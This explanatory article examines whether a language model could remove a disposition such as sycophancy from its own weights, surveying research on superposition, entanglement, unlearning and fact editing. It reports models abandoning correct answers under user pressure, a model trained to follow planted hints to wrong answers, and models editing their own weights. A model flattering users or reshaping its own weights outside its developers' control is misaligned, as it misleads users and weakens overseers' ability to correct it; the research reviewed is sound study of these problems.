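# Entangled representations in neural networks and whether an AI could remove one disposition from its own weights

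## What would it mean for an AI to remove one disposition from its own weights?

An artificial neural network, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, stores what it has learned in numbers called weights, which training adjusts until the network gives useful outputs. A large language model, a network that produces text, has billions of weights. A single fact or habit usually depends on many weights, and each weight usually affects many facts and habits. Researchers have spent years trying to change one thing in a trained network without changing the rest, for instance to correct a fact or remove a bad habit, with mixed results. In 2026 language models began to edit their own weights, and a model that can do so might try to remove one of its own tendencies. It is unclear whether it could do this without changing anything else.

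Sycophancy is a model's habit of siding with users at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for Brendan Canty's occupation and the model correctly answers that he is a musician. The user says this doesn't sound right, without giving a reason, and the model changes its answer to poet. In the paper's tests, the open model Llama-3.1-8B abandoned 70.5% of its correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions, when a user suggested a wrong one and asked if it was sure. Newer models vary a good deal. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 5 adopted a user's suggested answer, right or wrong, 78% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 only 21%. Sycophancy also does some harm beyond the wrong answers. In experiments described in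 *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people who talked with agreeable models came away with more extreme and more certain views.

Suppose the model reads its own conversations, concludes that this habit is a fault, and has permission to rewrite a copy of its weights.

### What there is to edit

A language model processes text in small pieces called tokens. Each token passes through a stack of layers, and each layer multiplies its input by tables of weights (matrices) and adds the result to a list of numbers called the hidden state. The numbers in that list are activations. Activations exist only while the model processes a particular input, but weights persist across conversations. Changing a weight can therefore alter every later answer, while changing an activation alters only one.

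A hidden state of several thousand numbers is a point in a space with as many dimensions. Many concepts and traits correspond to a direction in that space, and the further the hidden state lies along a trait's direction, the more strongly the trait shows in the output. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains how researchers strengthen or weaken character traits by adding a positive or negative multiple of the direction to the hidden state while the model runs. This technique, called steering, does not change the weights.

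To change the weights themselves, our model could make a direct edit. Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, supply their model with a ready-made one, which replaces a matrix W by

W − α u uᵀ W

Here u is a direction of length one and α is a fraction. The term u uᵀ W is the part of the matrix's output that lies along u, so the subtraction weakens that part by the fraction α and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. With α = 1, the matrix's output has no part along u. If a second trait also lies partly along u, the edit weakens that trait too.

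The other option is fine-tuning, which means training the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. For sycophancy, these could be dialogues in which the assistant keeps a correct answer when the user pushes back. An algorithm adjusts the weights in small steps to make such replies more likely. Fine-tuning doesn't require knowing which part of the network causes the sycophancy, but it also gives little control over which weights change.

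### Dispositions, capabilities and facts

Sycophancy is a disposition, a stable tendency to behave in a certain way across situations. A capability is something a model is able to do, whether or not it tends to do it. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction but calls the tendency a "propensity". A sycophantic model often has the capability to answer correctly. The model in the Canty example, for instance, gave the right answer before the user objected.

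The two also differ in what counts as an improvement. More of a capability is generally better. With a disposition, too much and too little can both do harm, and Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, build this into their mathematics. The standard model of a capability gives the chance of success on a task as σ(a(θ − b)), where θ is the system's ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. For a disposition they multiply two such curves:

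P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b₁)) · σ(a(b₂ − θ))

Success is now likely only when θ, the strength of the disposition, lies between a lower limit b₁ and an upper limit b₂. One example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The middle option has the highest expected value ($15), but a system that is too risk-averse may choose the certain $10, and one that is too risk-seeking may choose the 1% chance of $500.

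The same applies to agreeing with users. Ma and colleagues pair the Canty exchange with one in which the model wrongly names Tchaikovsky as the composer of a violin concerto, receives a reference note that names Max Bruch, and corrects itself. A model that never changed its answer would fail here. So the model in our example should aim to stop revising its answers without a reason, which is a much narrower goal than to stop revising them altogether.

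A stored fact is easier to edit than a disposition. "Max Bruch wrote this concerto" is one statement, and a few questions will show whether an edit has changed it. Nobody can list all the situations in which a disposition might show, and what looks like one disposition may be several. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) examined 13 versions of open models at successive stages of training and found two sycophantic behaviors with different origins. One of them, dropping a stated answer when the user objects, was largely absent from models that had only learned to predict text, but present in every model that had gone through the later stages. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent sign that yielding on facts shares a mechanism with overpraising a user's work. A model trying to remove its own sycophancy would therefore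 first have to decide which of these behaviors to remove.

### Three tests of a precise removal

He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, judge attempts to get rid of a bad behavior on three counts, and with one change they serve as a definition of precise removal:

1. The behavior stops.
2. It stays away when the model undergoes further training.
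3. Nothing else gets worse.

The third test changes. He and colleagues ask whether the model keeps its general abilities, but an edit can also damage another disposition, which an ordinary test of abilities would not detect.

Their experiments show that a model can do well on some of these tests and badly on others. They trained GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following planted hints to wrong answers. The model then switched from a right answer to the planted one on 70.3% of the questions it could otherwise solve. Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of honest reasoning cut this to 5.9%, and accuracy on questions without hints returned to the original model's level. By the first and third tests, the disposition was almost removed. But training on 6,000 unrelated reasoning examples raised the cheating rate to 11.1%, and in a separate run, training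 on 2,000 examples of the old cheating raised it to 35.5%.

A second method, gradient ascent, failed differently. It runs training in reverse to make the unwanted answers less likely. On the smaller model Qwen3-4B, it reduced cheating (choosing the planted answer) to 0.6%, a lower rate than fine-tuning achieved. But the share of hinted questions the model answered correctly also fell, from 42.9% to 0.7%.

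Damage is harder to notice in the sycophancy case. Shapira and colleagues searched Llama-3.1-8B for the weights behind sycophancy. For each weight w, they estimated how much less likely a set of sycophantic answers would become if they set w to zero. The estimate is −w · ∂ℓ/∂w, where ℓ rises as the answers become less probable. They left alone the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions. Of the rest, they set the 1,000 with the highest estimates to zero, about one in ten million of the model's weights.

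The edit made the model less likely to give in to users, but also less likely to accept valid corrections. On new questions it gave in 37.5% of the time, down from 57.4%, while zeroing 1,000 random weights of similar size made no difference. Most scores for reading, knowledge and programming barely changed. On MMLU, a broad exam in academic subjects, the model scored 57.7% after the edit and 57.0% before. The benchmarks did not show the second effect, which appeared when the researchers corrected the model's mistakes in the name of professors, textbooks and other sources that the prompt described as reliable. Such a correction multiplied the odds of the right answer by roughly 460 before the edit and roughly 17 after it.

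Fine-tuning a model to improve one behavior can also damage another. When Ma and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B to resist pressure, using a set of fact-checking questions, the rate at which it backed down without good reason fell by 32.9 points, but the rate at which it accepted real evidence also fell, by about 50 points. When they trained four models on both goals together, both behaviors improved in nine of the sixteen combinations of model and question set, so the damage is common but not inevitable.

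### Suppression and removal

Suppression stops a behavior from showing but leaves in place whatever produces it, whereas removal eliminates that source. The two may look identical from the outside. The clearest demonstration of the difference comes from a network small enough to inspect completely.

In *Hidden, Not Deleted*, Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) built networks that compress 16 features into 4 numbers and then reconstruct them. The features therefore have to share directions (superposition), and the researchers placed two of them, A and B, at opposite ends of one line. They then trained the output for B to stay off. Afterwards, that output no longer distinguished inputs with B from inputs without it. It ranked a random pair correctly 50.5% of the time, which is about chance. Restoring a single number, the offset that sets how easily the output switches on, raised this to 81.5%,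 which shows that most of the information was still in the network.

When Samanta and colleagues deleted the direction that carries B in the same networks, detection of B fell to chance, but the error in reconstructing A more than doubled. The contrast was less clear when training could also change the layer that forms the shared representation. B's signal then faded and restoring the offset no longer helped, though more flexible detectors still found traces of it.

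The same concern applies to larger networks. *Suppression or Deletion* (2026) reports that some methods reduce accuracy on the "forgotten" material to 0% but leave the material fully restorable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, notes that true removal often means changing all of a model's weights and may make the model less useful, so many methods aim only for suppression.

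The second test is the practical way to tell the two apart. But almost any model will learn to cheat from enough examples of cheating, so a relapse after such training is little evidence by itself that the disposition was still there. A relapse after unrelated training is stronger evidence, because the new examples could not have taught the behavior. The rise from 5.9% to 11.1% in GPT-OSS-20B is therefore more convincing than the larger rise to 35.5%.

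Suppression might be enough for our model if it lasts, but it would not be if developers keep training the model, as they usually do.

### The dilemma

If the weights behind a disposition also support something worth keeping, the model must either keep the disposition or edit the weights and accept wider damage. In the sycophancy case, an edit that stopped the model from yielding to baseless objections would also make it ignore good ones.

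This could be a false choice in two ways. First, the disposition may be separable after all, so that a better-aimed edit would remove it alone. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (Chen, Ying and colleagues, 2026) attributes the influence of a user's stated opinion to a small set of attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. Switching these off substantially reduced sycophancy and left factual accuracy largely intact. That is encouraging, but the model that Shapira and colleagues edited also kept its factual knowledge, and its loss appeared only when someone tried to correct it. Their overlap figures are perhaps stronger evidence that the disposition is separable. When they repeated the search for weights using only claims from reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same, compared with 70–85% when they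 repeated the original search with fresh examples. The two behaviors therefore share some weights, but apparently not all.

The second way out avoids the edit. In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) had models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero in the six models tested, and they still responded to genuine evidence. The weights don't change, so the disposition is still there whenever the model skips that step. Whether this counts as removing the disposition depends on whether the goal was to change the model's behavior or its weights.

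Nearly all the evidence on these questions comes from people editing models. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, on the companion website to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book on AI risk, described AIs as unable to reshape themselves because they did not understand their own weights, but predicted that this would change. In November 2026 Fan and colleagues reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited itself and become 6.6 points more accurate on problems it had not seen, but a 9-billion-weight model from the same family, with the same tools, wrecked itself. *Recursive Self-Editing* (2026) and *Self-WSP* (2026) describe similar self-editing loops from the same month. The goal in all three was to make a model better at solving problems, which is easier to score than the loss of a single disposition.

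## Why do networks use the same weights for many things, and does that make removal costly?

The edit that made Llama-3.1-8B less sycophantic changed only about one weight in ten million, but it also made the model worse at accepting valid corrections. Those weights evidently served both behaviors. Networks share weights for two reasons. They have more features to represent than they have room for, so even unrelated features overlap a little. Related behaviors may also use the same parts of the network because they need the same information. Removing a feature that merely overlaps with others affects them very little, but removing a part that other behaviors use can impair those behaviors a lot.

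### How a network stores more features than it has dimensions

Several open models have a hidden state of 5,120 numbers, which allows at most 5,120 directions at right angles to one another. If every feature needed its own such direction, the model could represent only 5,120 features in that hidden state. It has to represent many more, including people, places, grammar, programming languages and tones of voice. Networks exceed this limit by using directions that are only roughly at right angles, which is called superposition.

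The standard account comes from *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), in which Elhage and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic studied small networks trained on artificial data. They gave a network five features to represent in two dimensions. When all five were often active, the network represented the two most important at right angles and dropped the other three. When the features were sparse, meaning rarely active, it stored more features than it had dimensions. This causes interference, in which one feature produces a false reading of another.

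Sparsity matters because false readings can be filtered out when only one feature is active. The five directions are spaced evenly around a circle, 72° apart, and each feature's reading is how far the hidden state lies along its direction. If one feature is active at strength 1, its own reading is 1. Its two neighbors read 0.31 and the other two read −0.81, though none of them is active. An output that ignores readings of 0.31 or less therefore passes only the active feature.

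When two features that are not neighbors are active, they partly cancel, so each reads only 0.19, while the inactive feature between them reads 0.62. The same filter now lets through the absent feature and blocks the two present ones. If such pairs rarely occur together, the network rarely makes this mistake, and in exchange it can represent five features in two dimensions.

In higher dimensions, a layer can store far more features with little interference, because many more directions are nearly perpendicular to each other. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons, even if the next layer has to read each one with a weighted sum. This result concerns how many features a layer could store and doesn't establish how many a trained model actually has.

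### What one edit costs the other features

Take the direct edit from the previous section, which replaces a matrix W by

W′ = W − α u uᵀ W

where u is the direction to remove, with length one. Suppose that for some input the original matrix outputs v, a direction of length one that carries a capability we want to keep. Let c be the cosine of the angle between u and v, so that c = 0 if they are at right angles and c = 1 if they are the same. With α = 1, the edited matrix outputs v − cu, whose length is

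√(1 − c²)

The capability keeps 0.995 of its length at c = 0.1 and 0.8 at c = 0.6. A weaker edit does less damage but leaves some of u in place. If the edit removes a fraction α of u, the capability keeps 1 − α(2 − α)c² of its squared length. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.6, it keeps about 0.85 of its length, and half of the unwanted direction remains.

If directions were random, c would be tiny. The squared components of v along any 5,120 perpendicular axes add up to 1, so for a random v each averages 1/5,120, or about 0.02%. In a model with 100,000 features in random directions, one edit would therefore remove about 0.02% of a feature's squared length on average, and only about 0.4% from the most affected feature. At c = 0.6, the loss is 36%, more than 1,800 times the average.

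Training could hardly reduce the overlap between features below what random directions would give. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, gives a lower bound of d(d − m)/m for the total squared overlap of d features in m dimensions. For 100,000 features in 5,120 dimensions, that is an average squared overlap of 0.0185% per pair, compared with 0.0195% for random directions. Some overlap is unavoidable, but it is spread too thinly for a single edit to do much harm. However, a thousand edits in random directions would remove about a fifth of every feature's squared length, and long series of edits can make a model collapse.

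A feature's length after an edit is only a rough guide to how well it still works. At 80% of its usual strength, a feature may work perfectly well if later layers depend only on whether it is present, or it may fall below a threshold and stop working. The model has to be tested to find out how its behavior changes, because the calculation only measures how much of the signal the edit removes.

Real features are also not arranged at random. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) shows that when features tend to occur together, a network can arrange them so that their overlap reinforces the signal, in which case separating them would not help. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where concepts overlap because they are related. In its example, features for the objects in a hand game overlap with one another, as do features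 for coins, but the two groups don't overlap.

This is a problem for our model because the features with a large c are likely to be the ones closest in meaning to the disposition being removed. An edit against sycophancy would probably leave knowledge of chemistry intact but damage something like tact or openness to correction.

### Accidental connections in a trained model

Superposition also affects the connections between features, because they pass through the same crowded hidden state. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, looked for these effects in a one-layer network with 2.9 million weights and a hidden state of 256 numbers. They calculated the direct effect of each token, position and feature on the units it feeds into, which gave about 331 million connections, more than a hundred for every weight in the model.

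Some of these connections make no sense. When the model is completing the word ACETYLCHOLINE and has reached "IN", the right continuation is "E". But the strongest direct connection from "IN" is to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data, so this connection can only make predictions worse. It is apparently a by-product of squeezing so many connections through 256 numbers. The model still gets the word right because other connections outweigh this one.

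Accidents like this are common and mostly harmless. Turner and colleagues ranked the connections by how much each one changed the model's output, then deleted them starting with the weakest. Deleting 70% raised the model's prediction error by about 0.01 nats, so the probability it gave to the correct next token fell by about 1% on average. Deleting 85% raised the error by about 0.07 nats. The great majority of the connections with the largest effects were helpful, and in each family of connections, the most helpful one had at least ten times the effect of the most harmful one.

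However, even the useful connections outnumber the model's weights. The researchers estimate that keeping 2.4% of the connections would preserve 90% of the total benefit. That leaves around 8 million connections in a model with 2.9 million weights, so they cannot each have their own weight. Turner and colleagues could delete single connections only because they worked on an expanded copy of the model. No edit to the original model's weights corresponds to deleting one connection.

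There may be a better way to divide the weights. Goodfire's *Paper Summary* (2026) describes how researchers at the interpretability company split the 24 weight matrices of a 67-million-parameter language model into about 10,000 simple pieces. Each piece responds to one direction in its input and writes one direction in its output, and the pieces add up to the original weights. The researchers searched for pieces that matter on as few inputs as possible, then looked for ways to change the model's output by switching supposedly irrelevant pieces on and off.

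One of the model's pieces recognized the eyes of emoticons such as ;) and =). The researchers changed its output to the letter "o", without any training, and the model then completed every emoticon as a shocked face. The side effects were about as small as those of fine-tuning, though fine-tuning did somewhat better. An emoticon is a much narrower target than sycophancy, but the researchers could change this behavior almost by itself in a model that had not been built for easy editing.

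### Does ordinary training entangle things that could be separate?

Besides lack of room, the way networks are trained may also be a problem. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) proposes the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that ordinary training organizes knowledge badly even when the results look perfect. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, such as one way of adding numbers in calculus and another in physics. It is entangled if things that should be independent affect each other, as when the neurons that change the hair color in a picture also change the foliage behind it.

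Their main evidence is a pair of networks that produce identical-looking pictures of a skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and returns its color, so running it on every pixel produces the whole picture. The first came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by selecting the ones they liked. The researchers gave the second the same layout but random starting weights, then used stochastic gradient descent, the method of small corrective steps behind nearly all modern AI models, to train it to copy the picture.

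Because the networks are small, the researchers could draw the activity of each neuron as a picture too. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists through the layers, and distinct neurons represent the eyes, nose and mouth. The trained network is a patchwork that doesn't become symmetric until the last layer. Changing one weight in the Picbreeder network opens and closes the mouth, and changing another makes the skull wink. In the trained network, changing any weight distorts the picture in some meaningless way.

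Single neurons and weights might be the wrong things to look at, since some combination of weights in the trained network could control the mouth just as neatly. Kumar and colleagues checked this by plotting the main patterns of activity across neurons and by moving all the weights at once in random directions. The Picbreeder skull still changed in meaningful ways and the trained network's skull still didn't. This is evidence against such a combination but doesn't rule it out, because random directions could easily miss one that controls the mouth.

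If large models are like the second skull, removing a disposition is hard for two reasons. Because of fracture, deleting one mechanism behind the disposition would leave others in place, and because of entanglement, each deletion would harm something else. The evidence that large models are like this is weaker. Kumar and colleagues report that GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but not chickens, ducks and geese, which suggests that it had more than one way of counting. GPT-4 did not have this problem. In April 2025, GPT-4o could replace every other number in a list but failed at the same task with words. Such failures fit the hypothesis, but they could also come from too little training on one kind of problem.

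The paper also cites studies of models' internal workings, which found that the models do arithmetic using a collection of rules of thumb. These findings are more direct evidence, but mainly of fracture, and they show little about whether one ability can be removed without harming another. The skull network also learned just one picture, while a language model learns from trillions of words. Kumar and colleagues accept that more data might help a network form unified concepts, but leave open whether it does.

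Chindemi and Grewe (2026), in *The Ups and Downs of Backprop Weights*, define "weight entanglement" as different parts of what a network does depending on overlapping sets of weights, so that nobody can identify or change the weights for one part alone. They contrast this with an electric motor, where a mechanic can replace a worn bearing because it is a separate object with one job. If every part of the motor contributed to every function, any repair would mean retuning the whole machine.

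They accept sharing, which helps a network apply what it has learned in one setting to another, but they want each function to keep the same identifiable set of weights wherever the network uses it. They test for this by disabling those weights and checking whether that function fails while unrelated ones still work.

The cosine calculation leaves out the fact that the same weights can compute two concepts even when those concepts lie at right angles among the activations. Two behaviors can also depend on the same direction. For example, giving in to baseless objections and accepting good ones both require a model to notice that the user disagrees. If both behaviors rely on a single direction for this, then c = 1, and an edit that deletes the direction disables both. Chindemi and Grewe propose a design for more separable networks and give a first demonstration of it, but they do not measure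 how entangled today's language models are.

### A controlled test of entanglement

For a long time, the claim that entanglement makes removal do more damage to a network's other abilities was mostly an intuition. Researchers had compared easy and hard datasets, or better and worse unlearning algorithms, on the same model. But two datasets differ in many ways besides how entangled they are. In *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026) kept the data and the algorithms fixed and varied the model.

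The researchers trained six language models of 254 million parameters each on English Wikipedia, about 3.7 billion tokens. They wanted to remove knowledge of biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. To separate this knowledge from the rest, they used selective gradient masking, a training method that lets biology articles change only a small, designated part of the network. In each layer, this part was one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 units in the MLP, the block of neurons that follows attention. The six models used the method for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of their training steps.

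To check that this had worked, the researchers ran articles from each field through the models and measured in three ways how far the hidden states for biology lay from the rest. By all three measures, biology grew more separate as masking increased. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models fell into a more entangled group and a less entangled one. As a control, the researchers compared two sets of articles that the training had not tried to separate. These also grew more separate, but only a quarter to a third as much.

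Next they applied three unlearning methods to all six models, without giving the methods any information about how the models had been trained. They ran each method with several settings and five random seeds, and compared the results when the error on biology had risen by 0.4 nats, which corresponds to a drop of about a third in the probability of the correct next token. They measured the unintended damage by how much the error had risen on the other articles at that point.

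| Method | How it works | Cost to other knowledge in the least entangled models |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient ascent | Makes biology text less likely, concentrating on tokens the model predicts confidently, while training on other text | About 4 times lower than in the most entangled model |
| Weight divergence regularization | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their original values | About 1.3 times lower |
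| Representation misdirection | Pushes activations for biology toward random directions and holds other activations in place | About 4 times lower |

The result for gradient ascent is the clearest, because the models separate into the same two groups as before. With weight divergence regularization, the error ranges overlap. Representation misdirection did very little harm to any of the models, so the fourfold reduction in harm is small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did better than expected from its place in the order.

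The researchers also measured damage to the models' knowledge of medicine, chemistry and earth science, subjects close to biology that none of the unlearning methods tried to protect. With gradient ascent, the damage was again about four times greater in the most entangled model than in the least entangled ones. With weight divergence regularization, the models ranked in the same order by damage, but their error ranges overlapped. With representation misdirection, there was no clear order.

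Every model was trained on the same articles and went through the same unlearning, so the difference in results must come from the models themselves. That difference broadly follows the degree of separation, as one would expect if entanglement were a cause. But masking may have changed other things too, as Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge. The method separates biology by collecting it in a small part of the network, so biology in the separated models is probably more concentrated as well as less entangled, and the experiment doesn't show how much each contributes to the difference. There was also only one model at each level of masking, and all six were tiny by current standards.

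*Grokked Models are Better Unlearners* (2025) supports the broader point that unlearning depends on the state of the model. Grokking is a late stage of training in which a network that had seemed only to memorize its examples begins to generalize. In the paper's experiments, image models that had reached this stage were better at unlearning. Language models showed a similar advantage for individual examples they had learned in this way, across several unlearning methods.

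This means that training partly determined how much removing sycophancy would damage our model's other abilities, before the model could edit anything. It also gives a reason to doubt that the disposition alone determines the damage, because the six models knew much the same biology, yet some could lose it with a quarter of the damage that others suffered.

### Does it help to know where something is stored?

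A model that could find the exact weights behind a disposition might be able to change those and leave the rest alone, but early evidence was discouraging. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested causal tracing, a popular way to locate facts in a network. For example, given "The Space Needle is in the city of", GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, assigns "Seattle" a probability of 0.92. When the researchers scramble the representation of "Space Needle", this falls to 0.001. They then copy hidden states from the undamaged run back in, a few layers at a time. The fact appears to be in the layers that restore "Seattle".

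The researchers traced 652 facts this way and then tried to overwrite each one at various layers. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but they were not the layers where tracing found the fact. At layer 6, where edits are usually made, the correlation between the tracing result and the success of the edit was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

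One possible explanation is that a fact can be overwritten without changing the weights that store it. Every layer adds to the same hidden state, so a change at one layer can override what another layer contributes. Hase and colleagues also tried variants of the task, including erasing facts. In the variant most like tracing, the tracing results were somewhat related to editing success, but always editing an early or middle layer still worked better than using those results to choose a layer.

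Causal tracing may find the wrong place, so Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, chose in advance where the knowledge would be stored. They used questions and answers about fictitious authors. They first trained a model on the 90% it was supposed to keep, then taught it the other 10% while allowing only a randomly chosen tenth of the MLP's output vectors to change. Finally, they made the model unlearn that 10%, in one case by changing the vectors that held it and in the other by changing an equally large set elsewhere.

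Knowing which region of the network held the knowledge made no detectable difference to unlearning. Lee and colleagues tried four unlearning methods on two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and measured the balance between forgetting and retention in two ways. None of the differences came near statistical significance (every p-value was above 0.3), and in several cases targeting the wrong region worked slightly better. With five runs per condition, the experiment could have missed a small advantage but should have detected a large one. The researchers conclude that adjusting different sets of weights can produce much the same result. They also note that they forced the knowledge into a chosen region, and that knowledge learned in the normal way may behave differently.

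A newer experiment supports the opposite conclusion. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) planted the personal details of invented people, such as email addresses and phone numbers, in models of 1 and 7 billion parameters. They divided the people into six groups and trained the models on each group's details, changing only a randomly chosen 5% of the weights for each group. They chose three groups for the models to forget and three to remember.

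The researchers first tested whether existing unlearning methods find the right weights. They scored each method by the probability that a weight holding the unwanted details shows more sign of the edit than a weight without them, so 0.5 is chance. Three leading methods scored between 0.50 and 0.52. An "oracle" method, for which the researchers supplied the location of the details, scored about 0.91.

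The oracle also removed the targeted details more completely. After unlearning email addresses in the smaller model, its answers matched 1.6% of the original tokens, compared with 17.7% for SimNPO, the strongest of the ordinary methods. Both kept the details they were supposed to keep. In the larger model, SimNPO lowered scores on the academic exam MMLU by 25 to 31 points, depending on the type of detail removed, while the oracle never lowered them by more than 1.5 points.

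Boglioni and colleagues then briefly trained the models on the details of other invented people to see whether the forgotten details would return. Fewer email addresses came back after the oracle's edit than after any other. But for phone and driver's license numbers, SimNPO's edit was just as resistant to relearning, and in the larger model no phone numbers came back after an edit by a method with chance-level precision.

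These two experiments conflict less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues used the same algorithm in the right and wrong locations, which isolates the effect of location. The oracle in *LACUNA* used a different algorithm from the methods it was compared with, so some of its advantage may come from the algorithm instead. But *LACUNA* tested whether the material came back, and a method that hides knowledge by changing other weights could do well on forgetting and retention yet fail that test. Location may therefore matter more for lasting removal than for changing the model's answers.

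Knowing even roughly where a network stores something sometimes helps in removing it. *Where Identity Lives* (2026) made a model that handles both images and text forget particular people. Changing only the MLP layers that causal tracing ranked highest gave substantial forgetting with little other damage. Changing middle-ranked layers gave too little forgetting, and changing low-ranked or random layers made the model lose what it was meant to keep. But tracing also pointed strongly to the attention layers, and changing those barely made the model forget anything, so researchers relying on tracing alone might have edited the wrong component.

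These tests all used facts, which an experimenter can plant in chosen weights. Sycophancy is harder to check because it comes from training that changes weights throughout the network, and there is no known location to compare a search's result against. A model that searched its own weights might find a set it could edit to reduce its sycophancy, as the search on Llama-3.1-8B did. But it would still have to make the edit on a copy and test the copy's other behaviors to learn what else those weights do.

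## What happens to a model when single facts are edited?

Researchers have edited thousands of facts in language models, and these edits give the most complete evidence of how far the effects of a small weight change spread. With older methods, a few thousand edits leave a model unable to do even simple language tasks. Newer methods prevent most of this damage, which suggests that it came partly from the older methods and not only from entanglement in the network.

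### How an edit gives a subject a new answer

Most methods for editing facts choose a few layers and rewrite weights there directly, an approach called locate-then-edit. They treat the MLP in each layer as a store of keys and values. The first part of the MLP produces a list of numbers, called the key k, which reflects what the text is about. A matrix W then turns the key into a value, Wk, which the layer adds to the hidden state. In "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is", the key comes from "Darrieux", the last token of the subject's name, and the value helps the model answer "French".

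Suppose an editor wants the model to answer "English" instead. It first searches for a value v* that produces this answer when it replaces the old value. It then changes W so that the same key retrieves v*. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last*, give the simplest version of this step:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Multiplying W′ by k gives exactly v*. But the edit also changes the value for any other key q that isn't at right angles to k. If q has the same length as k, its value shifts by c(v* − Wk), where c is the cosine of the angle between the two keys. At c = 0.6, the other subject's value shifts by 60% of the change meant for Darrieux. Editing methods used in practice adjust the formula using statistics on typical keys. This reduces the average disturbance, but the value for a key very close to k still shifts by most of the change.

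ROME, which Kevin Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, makes one such edit in one layer. Their MEMIT, from the same year, spreads thousands of edits over several layers. AlphaEdit, a later method, allows only changes that preserve the values for a large sample of existing keys.

### How well single edits work

Researchers usually score an edit on three properties. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Mirage of Model Editing*, give an example in which the editor teaches a model that Grete Stern was married to Horacio Coppola:

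- **Reliability:** the model gives the new answer to the question used for the edit, "To whom was Grete Stern married?"
- **Generality:** it also gives the new answer to a rephrased question, "Who was the spouse of Grete Stern?"
- **Locality:** its answers to other questions stay the same, such as when the clock tower in London was built.

Published reliability scores for model editing are often around 96%. Yang and colleagues used six editing methods to try to correct questions that Llama-2-7b-chat had answered wrongly, and the edited models answered only 38.5% correctly. The usual tests fed the model the correct answer token by token as it wrote, and ignored anything it wrote after the answer should have ended. The edits had minor side effects, however, when each one started from a fresh copy of the model.

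An edit can produce the intended answer to a test question without changing the model's knowledge in any deeper sense. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers edited models to say that Danielle Darrieux's mother language was English, then gave them the sentence "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not". The models still answered "English". They also tended to answer "English" to the original question after an edit stating that her mother language was *not* English. All nine editing methods failed the negation test on all four datasets. The edits seem to have linked the name "Darrieux" to the word "English" largely regardless of the words between them.

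Even a single edit does more damage in programming. In *Understanding Robustness of Model Editing in Code LLMs*, Chhetri, Fereidouni and colleagues (2025) edited three code-writing models to reflect invented changes to Python, such as a new name for the function `tuple`. They then tested the models on problems that did not involve the changed function and that the unedited models could solve within five attempts. After a single edit with ROME, MEMIT or the related method PMET, the models solved between 28% and 91% of these problems, depending on the model and the editor. A program fails if any part of it is wrong, so this test may detect small disturbances that a short factual answer would not show.

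### Facts that should change together

An edit can also be too precise, changing one fact but not others that depend on it. In an example from *ChainEdit* (2025), a model is edited to change who Alice's father is. It then names the new father but still names the old mother, though its own knowledge and a simple family rule imply that her mother is the new father's spouse. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) called such consequences "ripple effects" and introduced a benchmark for them, RippleEdits. The best results on it came from leaving the weights unchanged and stating the new fact in the prompt, where the model can reason from it.

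In *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark to test five editors on GPT-J. On average, about 63% of the facts that should have changed with the edit did change, but so did about 65% of the related facts that should have stayed the same.

These rates depend heavily on the test. In *SUIT* (2025), three editing methods got only 19–26% of logically implied facts right after edits about well-known subjects. But on the benchmark's preservation test, AlphaEdit and the new SUIT method made no mistakes, while MEMIT scored 7%.

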